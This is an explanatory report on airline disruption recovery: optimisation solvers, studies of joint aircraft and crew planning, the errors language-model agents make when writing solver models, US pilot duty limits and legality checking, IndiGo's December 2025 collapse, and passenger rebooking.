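A person can compare every plan for three flights, but not for 500. A general-purpose solver starts by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, such as half an aircraft on a flight. The lowest cost in this easier problem is a *lower bound*, meaning that no real plan can cost less. The solver then divides the problem into cases, such as "Flight 3 is late" and "Flight 3 is not late", and discards any case whose lower bound is higher than the cost of a plan it already has.

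*Column generation* deals with models that have too many candidates to list, such as all legal pairings for a large airline. It works in a loop:

1. Start with a small set of pairings, such as the original schedule, and solve the fractional problem.
2. Read off a price for each flight, which is roughly what the plan would save if that flight no longer needed a crew.
3. Search for a new legal pairing that costs less than the prices of its flights added together. If two flights have prices of 170 and 30, a pairing that covers both for 120 is worth adding.
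4. Add it and solve again. When no such pairing remains, look for the best whole-number plan.

Jiang and colleagues use the same method to generate aircraft routes. They combine it with *Benders decomposition*, in which one program proposes routes and others check whether each airport has enough gates for them. If an airport doesn't, the check adds a constraint that rules out that combination of routes, and the first program proposes new ones.

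*Local search* starts from a complete schedule and keeps changing it. In *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (2025), de Bruin, van den Akker and colleagues describe a version they developed with KLM, the Dutch airline. The program picks a problem in the current schedule at random, such as two flights that overlap on one aircraft. It then tries a change that could fix it, such as swapping aircraft, crews or both, or delaying or cancelling a flight. It always accepts a cheaper schedule. It accepts a more expensive one with probability

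e^((c − c′) / T)

where c is the present cost, c′ is the new cost and T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. A change that adds 10 to the cost has a 37% chance of acceptance when T is 10, but less than 1% when T is 2. The early tolerance helps the program escape from schedules that no single change can improve.

To widen the search, the KLM program also temporarily lets flights overlap and crews exceed their duty limits, with a penalty that grows during the run. The final schedule is legal only if the penalties have removed every breach, so an airline using this kind of program should run a strict check on the finished plan. Local search also produces no lower bound, so the run doesn't show how much cheaper the best plan would be.

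Learned methods mostly help with the search. De Bruin and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Eikelenboom and Santos that learns which parts of the network to consider, which gives the solver a smaller problem. It handled about 327 flights in 70 seconds, but its plans seemed to cancel rather many flights. Another 2023 method, by Ding and colleagues, learns which kind of change a local search should try next, and solved a synthetic problem of 931 flights in 15 seconds. In such designs, a bad prediction should make a plan more expensive but not illegal, as long as the ordinary constraints still apply to the result. Those constraints don't protect against errors in a learned delay forecast that the model uses as a fixed input.

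### What recent studies measured

The KLM study is the most useful test of joint planning because it compares several methods on the same disruptions. It used 200 computer-generated disruptions to KLM's European network, which had about 500 flights a day and six aircraft types. In half of these disruptions, a quarter of the flights under way were late by 30 minutes on average. In the other half, an aircraft, a crew or both became unavailable for 6 to 12 hours. The network was real, but the disruptions were random and the researchers altered the costs to protect confidential data.

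For aircraft alone, an exact solver beat the local search slightly. Compared with simply passing delays down the line, it cut total costs by 1.45% in the delay cases, against 1.22% for the local search, but it took about 20 minutes instead of 13 seconds. The order reversed once crews came in:

| | Exact aircraft plan, then crews | Joint local search |
|---|---|---|
| Delay cases solved | 64% | 100% |
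| Unavailability cases solved | 43% | 100% |
| Change in passenger-related costs, delay cases | +47% | −42% |
| Average run time, delay cases | 1,163 seconds | 16 seconds |

The cost changes are again relative to passing delays on to later flights, and they include only the disruptions that every method in the comparison solved.

This result overstates the advantage of joint planning. The crew step in the sequential method could only delay or cancel flights, whereas a real crew desk would swap crews and call in reserves. The exact solver also covered only the next 36 hours, compared with 72 for the local search. When de Bruin and colleagues used local search for the aircraft and then the same crew step, they solved 94% of the delay cases and 91% of the others. The sequential method's success therefore depended heavily on the particular aircraft plan, and planning in sequence doesn't explain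 all of its failures. In the aircraft-only delay tests, the exact solver cancelled about four flights per disruption and the local search almost none, which may explain part of the difference.

The evidence for AIRS.ACR is weaker. *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* reports that in earlier experiments, handling aircraft and crew in separate stages often made it hard to find any feasible plan for large problems, but it gives no figures. According to the abstract, the system lowers recovery costs compared with manual or sequential methods, but the results include no manual or sequential plan for comparison. The results show only how much the passenger stage improved the system's own first answer, for example from 22.0 million to 10.7 million cost units in one test.

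| Study | Planned together | Test problems | Run time | Real disruptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Bruin and colleagues | Aircraft and pilots | About 500 flights a day, 72-hour window | 2 to 16 seconds on average | No, random disruptions on a real network |
| *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* | Aircraft and crews, with passengers afterwards | Five problems with 608 flights, 85 aircraft and 162 crew groups | About 9 minutes, close to the 10-minute target | Not claimed; "sized similarly to real-world problems" |
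| Jiang and colleagues | Flight times, aircraft and gates | Described as real-world data | Under 5 minutes | Not established by that description |

The run times are short enough for use in a control centre, and joint planning of aircraft and crews looks feasible for a medium airline's network. None of these results shows what would have happened if an airline had flown the plan. A replay of an actual storm, using the records as they stood at each hour, would be much better evidence.

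### What "feasible" and "optimal" certify

A *feasible* plan satisfies every constraint in the model. An *optimal* plan is a feasible plan with the lowest possible cost in the model. On large problems, the solver often stops before proving that a plan is optimal. It then reports an *optimality gap*, the difference between the cost of its best plan and a lower bound on the cost of any feasible plan. If a plan costs 60,000 and the gap is 5%, no feasible plan in the model can cost less than 57,000. Jiang and colleagues report gaps within 5% for all their test problems.

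These mathematical guarantees are useful, but they apply to the model, not to the airline. The Denver plan with a predicted cost of 40 was both feasible and optimal in the aircraft model. At KLM, the exact solver's aircraft plans were within 0.4% of optimal, and within 0.03% on average. But the solver's model left out the pilots, and after the crew step the same plans gave worse results than letting delays carry over to later flights.

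An "infeasible" result has the same limit. It means that no plan satisfies all of the model's constraints. A legal plan may still exist, for example if somebody entered a company preference as an absolute rule.

### How the model can mislead

Omitting a constraint does more harm when a solver chooses the plan than when the plan is chosen at random. The solver searches for the lowest-cost plan, and breaking a rule often saves money, so it tends to choose plans that the missing rule would have excluded. For example, if the model leaves out the link between passenger numbers and required flight attendants, the solver could take an attendant off a flight just before the rebooking desk fills it.

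Even when every constraint is right, the costs in the model can lead to a plan the airline doesn't want. De Bruin and colleagues reran their delay cases with costs that rewarded punctuality and ignored passengers' connections. The number of flights more than 15 minutes late fell from about 13 to 7, but missed connections rose from 44 to 61 and passenger-related costs rose by 15%. An airline might reasonably want either plan, so managers need to know which priority the costs reflect. Penalties need particular care because if skipping an inspection costs 500 in the model and cancelling a flight costs 600, the solver will skip the inspection rather than cancel the flight.

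Treating times as fixed hides how uncertain they are. The Denver model assumes a 40-minute turnaround in Salt Lake City. If a queue for deicing extends it to 65 minutes, Flight 2 would land at 20:05 even under the joint plan, five minutes after the crew's limit. The airline would then have to cancel Flight 2, and the plan would cost 230 instead of 60. AIRS.ACR and the KLM program both assume that a delay doesn't change a flight's duration, which may be wrong when every delayed aircraft joins the same queue for the runway. Running the model again with longer taxi and turnaround times is a simple way to check whether the recommended plan still works.

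A short planning horizon can move disruption to the next day. AIRS.ACR treats everything after the end of its recovery window as fixed, and the windows in its tests last about one day. Even if every aircraft finishes in the right city, a plan with low costs up to midnight can use up the reserve crews needed for the next day's first departures. Extending the horizon helps but takes more computing time, which is why the KLM researchers limited their exact solver to a 36-hour horizon.

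### Language-model agents and solver calls

A language-model agent adds a translation step before all of this. Suppose a controller types, "Keep two reserve crews in Denver until 18:00." The agent has to find the relevant records, turn the sentence into something a solver can use, run the solver and describe the result. If r(t) is the number of unassigned reserve crews in Denver at time t, the request becomes

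r(t) ≥ 2 for every t before 18:00

The agent might apply the limit only at 18:00, or count crews that have already gone off duty. It might also add a small penalty for using the reserves instead of forbidding it. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for detecting errors in generated models, has separate categories for softening a hard constraint and for turning a preference into a hard constraint. With any of the agent's errors, the solver runs normally and returns a complete plan, which the agent can describe as keeping two crews in reserve.

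Some agents only set values in a solver that engineers have built, while others write new constraints or the entire model. The risk grows with how much the agent writes, and most published tests cover agents that write entire models. An agent could also compose a plan without a solver, but *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known method of this kind got worse beyond about 20 variables. Later systems have done better after special training, but they can't certify their answers as a solver can.

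Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*, call it a "silent failure" when generated code runs and returns a feasible solution but encodes the wrong problem. They wrote 190 retail stock-planning problems in which several constraints interact, and compared the results with hand-made models. In the worst case, 91.1% of a language model's programs returned a feasible solution and only 0.5% were correct. For the strongest language model they tested, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. Their own method raised the share of correct programs to 31.1%. *NLData2Opt* (2026) reports the same pattern on other problems, where more of the generated models run than reach the right cost.

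Sending error messages back to the language model, a common repair method, does little to fix silent wrong answers. Peran and colleagues cite an estimate that only 21–31% of failures are pure coding errors. The rest can run without producing an error message. *OptiMind* (2025) found recurring mistakes that would matter in a recovery model, including swapped signs for inflow and outflow in network models, which would break flow balance, and missing constraints that should link one decision to another. In an airline model, such a link might require a flight to have both an aircraft and a crew.

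Lian and colleagues look for missing constraints by changing a number drastically and solving again. If a limit matters, cutting it to almost nothing should change the cost or make the problem infeasible. If the cost changes by less than 5%, the constraint is probably missing. This test would work on the Denver case, where moving the crews' finishing time from 20:00 to 16:30 leaves the aircraft-only plan at 40 because the model has no crew limit. But a model with the limit entered as 21:00 instead of 20:00 would pass, because it still responds to the change.

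In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare the generated code with the mathematical model that the language model wrote alongside it. Their program searches for a decision that one version allows and the other forbids, which would show that the two describe different problems. They applied it to 18,204 outputs from six sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from 2024. The code demonstrably matched the mathematics in only 43.2% of the outputs. Among the 4,931 outputs with the correct final answer, 343 had no such match, so a correct answer on one test doesn't prove that the code is right.

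The other detectors tested did poorly on this task. ReLoop's test flagged 9.5% of the mismatches, though it is meant to find missing parts, not every difference between two models. Opt-Verifier, which asks a language model to judge the structure, flagged 86.9% of the mismatches but also 58.2% of the matching pairs, so many false alarms that a controller would soon ignore them.

After automatic repair, code and mathematics matched in 88.2% of outputs, but only 40.2% both matched and gave the correct answer. In most of the rest, the two versions agreed but missed the benchmark's answer. Two checks that read the same crew record have the same weakness. *TACIT* (2026) makes the related point that a requirement missing from the description can't readily appear in the model. If a controller forgets to mention that the Boise runway closes at 22:00, comparing the agent's own documents won't reveal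 the omission.

None of these studies tested airline recovery, and newer language models would probably score better. Peran and colleagues also cite error rates of 15–54% in the benchmarks' reference answers. The studies' percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an airline's agent would go wrong. The studies do show that a program can run and return "optimal" while encoding the wrong problem, and that current detectors miss many such programs or raise too many false alarms.

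Problem size is another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues' checker settled nearly all problems with fewer than 100 constraints within ten seconds, but only 4 of the 14 with 1,000 or more. Each AIRS.ACR test problem has 1,478 airport slots, and the model's constraints on slot capacity come on top of those for aircraft and crew.

For these reasons, an airline should not let an agent write a recovery model during a storm. Engineers can build and test the solver beforehand and give the agent a short list of settings it may change, such as the number of reserves to hold or the flights to protect. The agent should not be able to change the legal constraints. Ordinary code, not the language model, should display each setting as the solver received it: "Denver reserves: at least 2, at all times until 18:00, mandatory." A controller can compare that line with the original request in a few seconds, but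 nobody could check a page of generated equations that quickly.

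## Checking that crews can legally and safely fly the plan

A solver can report a plan as feasible even when it contains an illegal pairing, so an airline needs a separate check that the finished plan is legal. Whoever builds or approves that check has to know the legal limits.

### What US law limits

Part 117 of Title 14, *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements*, covers pilots on US airlines' passenger flights. Flight attendants have separate rules, and cargo airlines can choose whether to follow Part 117.

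On a disrupted day, crews most often run into the limit on the *flight duty period*, the time from reporting for duty until the aircraft is parked after the last flight. The limit depends on when the pilots start and how many flights they have. eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, the government's online text as of June 2026, gives these maximum hours for a crew with no extra pilots to share the flying:

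| Scheduled start | 1 or 2 flights | 4 flights | 6 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–03:59 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 04:00–04:59 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 05:00–05:59 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| 06:00–06:59 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| 07:00–11:59 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| 12:00–12:59 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| 13:00–16:59 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| 17:00–21:59 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 22:00–22:59 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 23:00–23:59 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Under *14 C.F.R. § 117.13*, the airline may not assign, and the pilot may not accept, a duty scheduled to exceed the limit. If the pilot's body clock has not adjusted to the local time zone, the limit drops by 30 minutes, and the start time in the table is the time in the last zone the pilot was adjusted to. A checker therefore needs to know where a pilot is now and where she has been for the past few days.

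Flight time has its own limit. A two-pilot crew may fly for up to nine hours if it reports for duty between 05:00 and 19:59, and up to eight hours otherwise. Flight time starts when the aircraft first moves under its own power, so time spent queuing for a runway counts toward the limit.

The law also limits total flight and duty time over longer periods. eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* allows up to 100 hours of flight time in any 672 consecutive hours (28 days) and 1,000 in any 365 days. Flight duty periods may total up to 60 hours in any 168 consecutive hours (seven days) and 190 in any 672.

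Before each duty, a pilot must have 10 consecutive hours of rest, including a chance to sleep for eight hours without interruption. The pilot must also have had 30 consecutive hours free of all duty within the past 168. Under an FAA clarification posted by the law firm Hogan Lovells, two flights belong to the same flight duty period unless the required rest comes between them. Suppose a crew finishes at 22:30, the record shows 21:30, and the crew reports again at 07:45. The record shows 10 hours 15 minutes of rest, but the pilots had only 9 hours 15 minutes. Legally, the second day continues the first day's flight duty period, so the crew was already far over the limit for that period before reaching the aircraft.

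Checking a reserve pilot's duty limit also requires the time the on-call period started. Suppose a pilot is on call at home from 05:00 and reports at 14:00 for two flights. The table allows 12 hours from then, until 02:00. But Part 117 also limits on-call time and flight duty combined, in this case to 16 hours from the start of the on-call period, so the pilot has to finish by 21:00. A solver given only the report time would allow five hours too many.

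Finally, each pilot must state before a flight that they are fit for duty. If a pilot reports being too tired to fly safely, the airline may not let that pilot continue, no matter how many legal hours remain.

### A one-hour error in a report time

Two pilots report at 06:00 for four flights. Their first flight is late, and after they have reported for duty, the scheduling system moves their recorded report time to 07:00. That afternoon a recovery tool changes their last two flights, and under the new plan they park the aircraft at 19:30.

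| | According to the record | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Report time | 07:00 | 06:00 |
| Flight duty period | 12.5 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Limit for four flights | 13 hours | 12 hours |
| Result | 0.5 hours under | 1.5 hours over |

The one-hour error shifts the result by two hours because it makes the day look shorter and raises the limit. The limit changes only when the error crosses a boundary in the table. If the pilots had reported at 08:00 and the record showed 09:00, the limit would be 13 hours either way. Around 13:00, a later start lowers the limit, so the two effects cancel out.

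The pilots could legally finish at 19:30 only with an extension. *14 C.F.R. § 117.19* allows up to two extra hours when unforeseen operational circumstances arise before take-off. Part 117 defines these as unplanned events too short for the airline to adjust its schedule, such as unforecast weather, a broken aircraft or an unexpected air traffic delay. The FAA's lawyers have confirmed that the captain and the airline must both agree to the extension, and that the two can nearly always cancel the flight instead. A pilot may have only one extension of more than 30 minutes before the next 30-hour rest. The extension may not take the pilot over the cumulative duty limits, and the airline must report it to the FAA within 10 days.

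The storm might justify an extension here, but a wrong record alone probably wouldn't. FAA's *N 8900.764*, a notice to its inspectors, says an airline must take corrective action when the cause was within its control, and an airline presumably controls its own records. But nobody asks for an extension, because the record shows half an hour to spare.

If a further delay means the last flight parks at 20:10, the recorded duty is 13 hours 10 minutes. The captain and the airline agree to what looks like a ten-minute extension, too short to count against the one longer extension or to need a report. The real duty is 14 hours 10 minutes against a limit of 12 hours, and no extension before take-off can make that legal.

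The pilots know when they reported, so they may well catch this. But they would have to look up the limit themselves, late in a long day, while the airline's system shows them as legal.

### An independent legality checker

Rule-based checkers such as GE's already test whether crew assignments are legal. The design below is meant to make such a checker independent enough to catch the solver's mistakes, but none of the vendors discussed here has published results for a checker built this way.

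The checker should have its own code, written from the regulations by people who did not write the solver. Suppose the solver's programmers counted duty hours by calendar week. A pilot who works 35 hours from Thursday to Sunday and 30 from Monday to Wednesday could stay under the 60-hour limit in both calendar weeks despite working 65 hours in 168 consecutive hours. A checker that reuses the solver's function for adding up hours would repeat the mistake.

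The checker should take report times from a source other than the roster. The best source is the system that recorded the pilots' arrival, such as a badge reader or phone check-in, and later schedule changes must not overwrite those recorded times. If that system has no entry for a crew, the checker should return "cannot determine" rather than use the roster.

It should also give a reason for every pass as well as every failure. For the crew in the example, the output might look like this:

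| Rule | Facts used | Limit | Planned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight duty period | Badge reader, 06:00; four flights | 12 h | 13 h 30 min | Fail by 1 h 30 min |
| Flight time | Two flights flown, two planned | 9 h | 7 h 20 min | Pass by 1 h 40 min |
| Duty in any 168 hours | Check-in and parking times | 60 h | 54 h 30 min | Pass by 5 h 30 min |
| Rest before duty | Released 19:45, reported 06:00 | At least 10 h | 10 h 15 min | Pass by 15 min |
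| Extension over 30 minutes | 45 minutes used on Tuesday, no 30-hour rest since | One | Would be the second | Not available |

A scheduler can see from the first row which fact to question. The last row shows that the law doesn't allow an extension, so the scheduler doesn't need to call the captain about one. The fourth row also deserves attention because it passes by 15 minutes, and that result is reliable only if the release time is accurate to within 15 minutes.

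Every rule needs a start date, an end date and a reference to the order that created it, as India's new pilot duty rules show. In *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*, civil aviation minister Naidu told Parliament that the rules had taken effect in two phases, on 1 July and 1 November 2025. Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026) instead describes the second phase as deferred after disruption at IndiGo, the country's largest airline. Most likely, the second phase took effect and the regulator then relaxed parts of it. *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027* (Sam, 2026) reports that the regulator has now extended the deadline for full compliance for the third time, to 31 March 2027.

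An Indian airline's checker would therefore have needed several versions of the rules within 18 months, some with exemptions for a single airline. It would also have had to apply the right version to each duty in a pairing that ran from March into April. If an airline overwrites the old rules, it can't later show that a past roster was legal at the time.

### What the checker cannot catch

Separate code doesn't help if both programs read the same false report time. A badge reader avoids that problem for the start of the day, but it can't show whether a hotel room was ready last night. For facts like that, the airline needs the record checks described earlier.

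The solver and the checker can also both lack the same rule. If their programmers worked from the same summary of the regulations, and it left out the 30-minute reduction for pilots in an unfamiliar time zone, the checker would approve an illegal plan from the solver. Rules from labour agreements are especially easy to miss because they aren't in the federal code. Having someone in crew scheduling and someone from the pilots' union read the list of rules is a simple safeguard.

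The checker also cannot detect fatigue in a crew whose schedule is within the limits. A crew released at 22:00 may report at 08:00, exactly ten hours later. The trip to the hotel, a meal and the trip back leave little more than the eight hours for sleep, and a pilot who lies awake until 01:00 gets perhaps five or six. The checker passes that crew, just as a checker would have passed the Corporate Airlines crew before the Kirksville crash.

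The Indian rules began with a dispute about such schedules. The Bangladesh Monitor's *DGCA revises duty time rules for pilots* (2024) reports that many pilots had complained of airlines overworking them while staying within the old rules. This is a press account of complaints and doesn't measure fatigue. Legal limits are judgements, and regulators sometimes change them. When the Indian regulator cut the maximum number of landings in a night duty from six to two, a three-landing night became illegal although it was no more tiring than before.

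The checker's output should read "no breach found" rather than "safe", because staff could take "safe" to mean that somebody had considered how tired the pilots are, which only the pilots can report.

### IndiGo in December 2025

IndiGo's failure came from rosters so close to the limits that ordinary delays left flights without crews who could legally fly them.

India's regulator, the DGCA, announced the new rules in January 2024. They lengthened weekly rest from 36 to 48 hours and extended the official night by an hour, to 06:00. According to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Airline operators to comply with revised regulations by 1st June 2024*, they also limited duties that run into the night to 8 hours of flight time, a 10-hour flight duty period and two landings. Airlines originally had until June 2024 to comply, but the rules took effect in two phases, in July and November 2025. Naidu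 told Parliament that IndiGo had assured the authorities of full compliance and readiness for the winter schedule.

The airline then cancelled more flights in November than any other Indian carrier. At a meeting in the first week of December, it acknowledged that it had failed to anticipate how many crew the new rules would require, according to Business Standard's *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December*. By then it was cancelling 170 to 200 flights a day.

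IndiGo explained itself on 3 December in a press statement, which its parent company attached to a stock exchange filing, InterGlobe Aviation's *Clarification on news item appearing in moneycontrol.com dated December 04, 2025* (2025). IndiGo listed minor technology glitches, the winter schedule, bad weather, congestion and the new duty rules, and said their combined effect was impossible to anticipate. In a later reply to the regulator, which Asianet Newsable reported, IndiGo added that poor punctuality had reduced the number of available crews. This is plausible, because a crew planned to finish 20 minutes before its duty limit can't legally fly its last leg if the day runs 40 minutes late. The airline then needs another crew, which can't do its own work.

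On 5 December, during what it called a network "reboot", IndiGo operated only 706 flights, compared with more than 2,300 on a normal day. From 3 to 5 December it cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, affecting more than 300,000 passengers. Deccan Chronicle reports 5,689 cancelled IndiGo flights and about 900,000 affected passengers for all of December, although weather also caused cancellations that month. The regulator temporarily exempted the airline from two of the new rules. By the time Naidu spoke, IndiGo was again operating more than 1,800 flights a day.

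A four-member committee set up by the DGCA delivered its findings on 26 December. The regulator called the report confidential, according to Business Today's *DGCA panel submits confidential report on IndiGo’s mass flight disruptions* (2025), so the public knows it only from the DGCA's January summary. That summary attributes the disruptions to over-optimisation of operations, inadequate preparation for the new rules, deficiencies in system software support, and weaknesses in management structure and operational control. FlightGlobal quotes the committee's view that IndiGo designed its rosters "to maximise duty periods", relied increasingly on deadheading and aircraft swaps, and left minimal recovery margins. A DGCA statement in Free Press Journal's *IndiGo Now Has Enough Pilots To Meet New Duty Norms* describes rosters built "at the limits of permissible duty periods".

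The DGCA fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, about $2.45 million, and warned its chief executive and chief operating officer. *IndiGo flight disruptions* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the regulator also told the airline to relieve the head of its operations control centre of his duties. IndiGo had to pledge a further 500 million rupees as a guarantee, which the regulator will release in stages as the airline completes reforms, including some to its digital systems.

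Most of the fine, 204 million rupees, was for failing to comply with the new rules from 5 December to 10 February. The two exemptions covered almost the same period. It is unclear from the summary how the fine relates to the exemptions, but an airline under an exemption would be wise to have its checker mark each duty that is legal only because of the exemption.

The phrase "deficiencies in system software support" doesn't identify a program or a fault. It could refer to a rostering tool that handled the new rules badly, a recovery tool that was too slow for the backlog, or something else. IndiGo is therefore not a documented case of a silent wrong answer.

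### Whether IndiGo was short of pilots

The Federation of Indian Pilots says the rest rules did not cause the collapse. Its president, C. S. Randhawa, told The Core that IndiGo may have been short of 60 or 70 captains, enough to explain five or ten cancellations but not thousands. He blamed the winter schedule, saying the airline had added about 150 flights to it.

An internal document from a separate review seems to support him. Hindustan Times reports that IndiGo had 4,575 pilots in November for 307 Airbus aircraft, 891 more than a benchmark of six two-pilot crews per aircraft. But the benchmark doesn't account for how much an airline flies at night. Mathrubhumi's *IndiGo assures stable operations after FDTL relaxations conclude* reports that in January IndiGo told the regulator it needed 4,330 pilots (2,280 captains and 2,050 first officers). Against that figure, the November surplus would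 be only 245. The comparison is rough because the two counts may not cover the same fleets and the schedule had changed in between.

A national total also doesn't show where the pilots are or how many more hours they can legally work. An airline can have 245 spare pilots and still have none in Delhi who can legally make a third landing that night.

Sharma reports that the DGCA blamed systemic failures in planning, oversight and operational control, and not external shocks alone. IndiGo later described the disruption as a one-off that arose from partly unforeseen circumstances, in a summary included in the Competition Commission of India's *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application* (2026). The airline claimed that the DGCA had reached the same conclusion, but the published findings don't support that. Naidu also said that all other Indian airlines were operating smoothly.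 They faced the same rules and much of the same weather, so IndiGo's own planning is the better explanation, though none of them had a network of its size to recover.

### The price of a margin

The committee's criticism of over-optimisation applies to any solver that limits duty length only by the legal maximum. If a duty of 12 hours 55 minutes costs less than one of 12 hours, the solver will choose the longer duty, because the model includes no penalty for the extra 55 minutes.

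But spare time costs money every day, and an airline needs it only on some days. Sam reports that airlines claim the full Indian rules require about 25% more pilots. IndiGo's managing director, Rahul Bhatia, argues in Free Press Journal's *IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules* that the rules reduce cockpit productivity and make Indian airlines less competitive. The pilots' federation replies in The Tribune's *Pilots’ body seeks withdrawal of flight duty time relaxations, questions DGCA decision* that nobody has shown an industry-wide shortage of pilots, and that airlines should adjust their schedules and keep enough reserves. Airlines benefit from a high estimate of how many pilots the rules require, and pilots benefit from a low one. The federation wants the government to examine each airline's staffing data independently.

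In a hypothetical example, an airline plans 100 crews for 12.5-hour duties against a 13-hour limit. A storm makes 40 of them more than 30 minutes late, including 10 more than 90 minutes late. With 10 reserve crews, the airline can replace 10 of the 40 crews that run out of time, and has to cancel flights or seek extensions for the other 30. If it had planned 11.5-hour duties, only 10 crews would have run out of time, and the reserves would have covered them all. The same amount of work would then take about 9% more crews. That is much cheaper than adding 30 reserve crews, but the extra crews would bring no benefit on a calm day.

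In practice, an airline can't cut an hour from a crew's duty without removing a whole flight. Reserve crews also have uses that shorter duties don't, such as covering for illness. Most airlines will want both shorter duties and reserve crews, and they can estimate how much of each from their own delay records.

The fine understates what a collapse costs an airline. A senior DGCA official told The New Indian Express that it was the maximum the rules allow (*DGCA slaps IndiGo with Rs 22 crore fine for massive flight disruptions*). IndiGo's refunds had already passed 7.5 billion rupees when Naidu spoke, more than 30 times the fine. Refunds mostly return money for flights the airline did not operate, but the airline still lost that revenue. The case for a margin is strongest at an airline like IndiGo, with a large network and many duties near the limit, because one late crew there can delay several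 others.

A recovery tool can apply a margin without changing the published roster. The airline sets a planning limit, say one hour below the legal limit, and the solver may exceed it only for crews that a scheduler approves by name. On the worst days schedulers will need to do this often, since a late but legal flight is usually better for passengers than a cancelled one. The checker should still test every plan against the legal limit.

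The planning limit also partly protects against bad records. It would have ruled out the plan that ended at 19:30, because the recorded duty of 12.5 hours exceeds the planning limit of 12. But a plan that ended at 19:00 would have passed with a recorded duty of exactly 12 hours, even though the pilots would actually have been on duty for 13 hours against a legal limit of 12. The airline would need the time from the badge reader to catch that error.

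## Rebooking passengers

Once an airline knows which flights its crews can legally operate, it has to find seats for the passengers on the others. A bad day can leave thousands of people needing new flights within an hour, so airlines automate much of this work. Rebooking errors seldom injure anyone, but many are silent. A refund website that Southwest Airlines built in December 2022 is probably the clearest documented case of airline software failing silently in a disruption.

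### From a cancelled flight to a new ticket

The procedure differs between airlines, but it usually has six steps.

1. Find the affected bookings. These belong to everyone on a cancelled flight and everyone whose late arrival leaves too little time for a connection. The program must skip people who have already rebooked themselves in the app, or it will move them twice.
2. Rank them. Airlines can weigh the fare, loyalty status, the length of the delay and any onward connection. EU law gives priority to passengers with reduced mobility, the people accompanying them, and children travelling alone.
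3. Match them to free seats.
4. Reissue the tickets. The reservation holds a seat on a flight, while the ticket records which flights the passenger has paid for. If the program changes only the reservation, the check-in desk finds a seat with no valid ticket behind it.
5. Notify the passengers.
6. Handle refusals and refunds. Some people will want another flight or their money back, and the seats they turn down should go back to step 3.

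A confirmation sent before ticketing may promise a seat that the airline can't provide. But the airline can't wait until the tickets are ready to tell passengers about the disruption. The US Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023), the penalty order against Southwest, sets out the rule that an airline must tell passengers within 30 minutes of learning of a cancellation, a diversion or a delay of at least 30 minutes. In practice, that means sending one message about the cancellation and a later one with the new ticket.

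### Matching passengers to seats

The third step is an *assignment problem*. Each group g consists of people who have to travel together, and each option o is a flight or series of flights to their destination. The model uses these symbols:

- x(g,o) is 1 if group g gets option o and 0 if it doesn't.
- w(g) is 1 if group g gets nothing and has to wait, and 0 otherwise.
- n(g) is the number of people in group g.
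- c(g,o) is the cost of giving option o to group g, such as the hours of delay multiplied by n(g).
- k(g) is the cost of leaving group g waiting.
- s(f) is the number of free seats on flight f.

The program has to

minimise Σ c(g,o) · x(g,o) + Σ k(g) · w(g)

Every group either gets one option or waits, so for every group g,

(sum of x(g,o) over all options) + w(g) = 1

No flight can take more people than it has seats, so for every flight f,

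sum of n(g) · x(g,o) over all groups and all options that use f ≤ s(f)

Connection times determine which options a group may have at all. An option qualifies only if

departure time − group's arrival time ≥ minimum connection time for that group

The same minimum connection time applies at any later change of aircraft. A passenger who lands at 14:20 and needs 40 minutes can take a 15:10 departure, but a wheelchair user who needs 60 minutes can't. A program that uses 40 minutes for everybody will book the wheelchair user on a connection they are bound to miss.

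If everyone travels alone and each option is a single flight, a computer can solve the problem exactly and quickly, even for thousands of people. Groups and connecting flights make it harder. A simpler program might go down the ranked list and give each group the best option left. Suppose the 17:00 flight has three free seats and the 17:30 has one. If a frequent flyer travelling alone ranks first, the simpler program puts them on the 17:00, and then neither flight has room for the family of three ranked second. The model would normally put the frequent flyer on the 17:30 and the family on the 17:00.

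### A seat count that goes out of date

The number of free seats, s(f), can change while the program is working. Suppose 60 passengers have missed a connection, and at 14:00 the program finds 45 free seats on the 18:00 flight. While it is matching passengers to seats, another batch, for a different cancelled flight, takes 12 of them. The program is still using the old count of 45, so it confirms 45 people for the 33 remaining seats and puts the other 15 on a waiting list.

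All 45 receive a normal confirmation, so the 12 without seats have no reason to look for another flight. Staff have no reason to help them either, because the waiting list shows only 15 names. The mistake becomes clear when the check-in system can't assign them seats, or at the gate shortly before 18:00. By then the airline has probably filled other seats they could have had at 14:00. On a short flight within the EU, it could also owe each of them €250 for denied boarding, or €3,000 in total.

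An airline can prevent this by locking the seats or by rechecking them at ticketing.

| | No protection | Locking before matching | Rechecking at ticketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats the program plans with | 45 | 33 | 45 |
| Passengers it confirms | 45 | 33 | 33 |
| Confirmed passengers with no seat | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Passengers staff know they still have to place | 15 | 27 | 27 |

With locking, the program locks seats in the reservation system before it matches passengers to them. In this example the other batch locks its 12 seats first, so the program can lock only 33. The lock needs a time limit, perhaps five minutes. Otherwise a program that crashes halfway could leave seats locked, and the flight would depart with empty seats that stranded passengers could have used.

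With rechecking, the reservation system checks that a seat is left and removes it from the count in a single operation that no other program can interrupt. Separate operations wouldn't be enough, because two programs could both read the count before either changed it. The first 33 requests succeed. The next 12 fail before any confirmation goes out, and those passengers return to the queue. The check also has to treat a group as a unit, so that a family of four isn't split up when only two seats are left.

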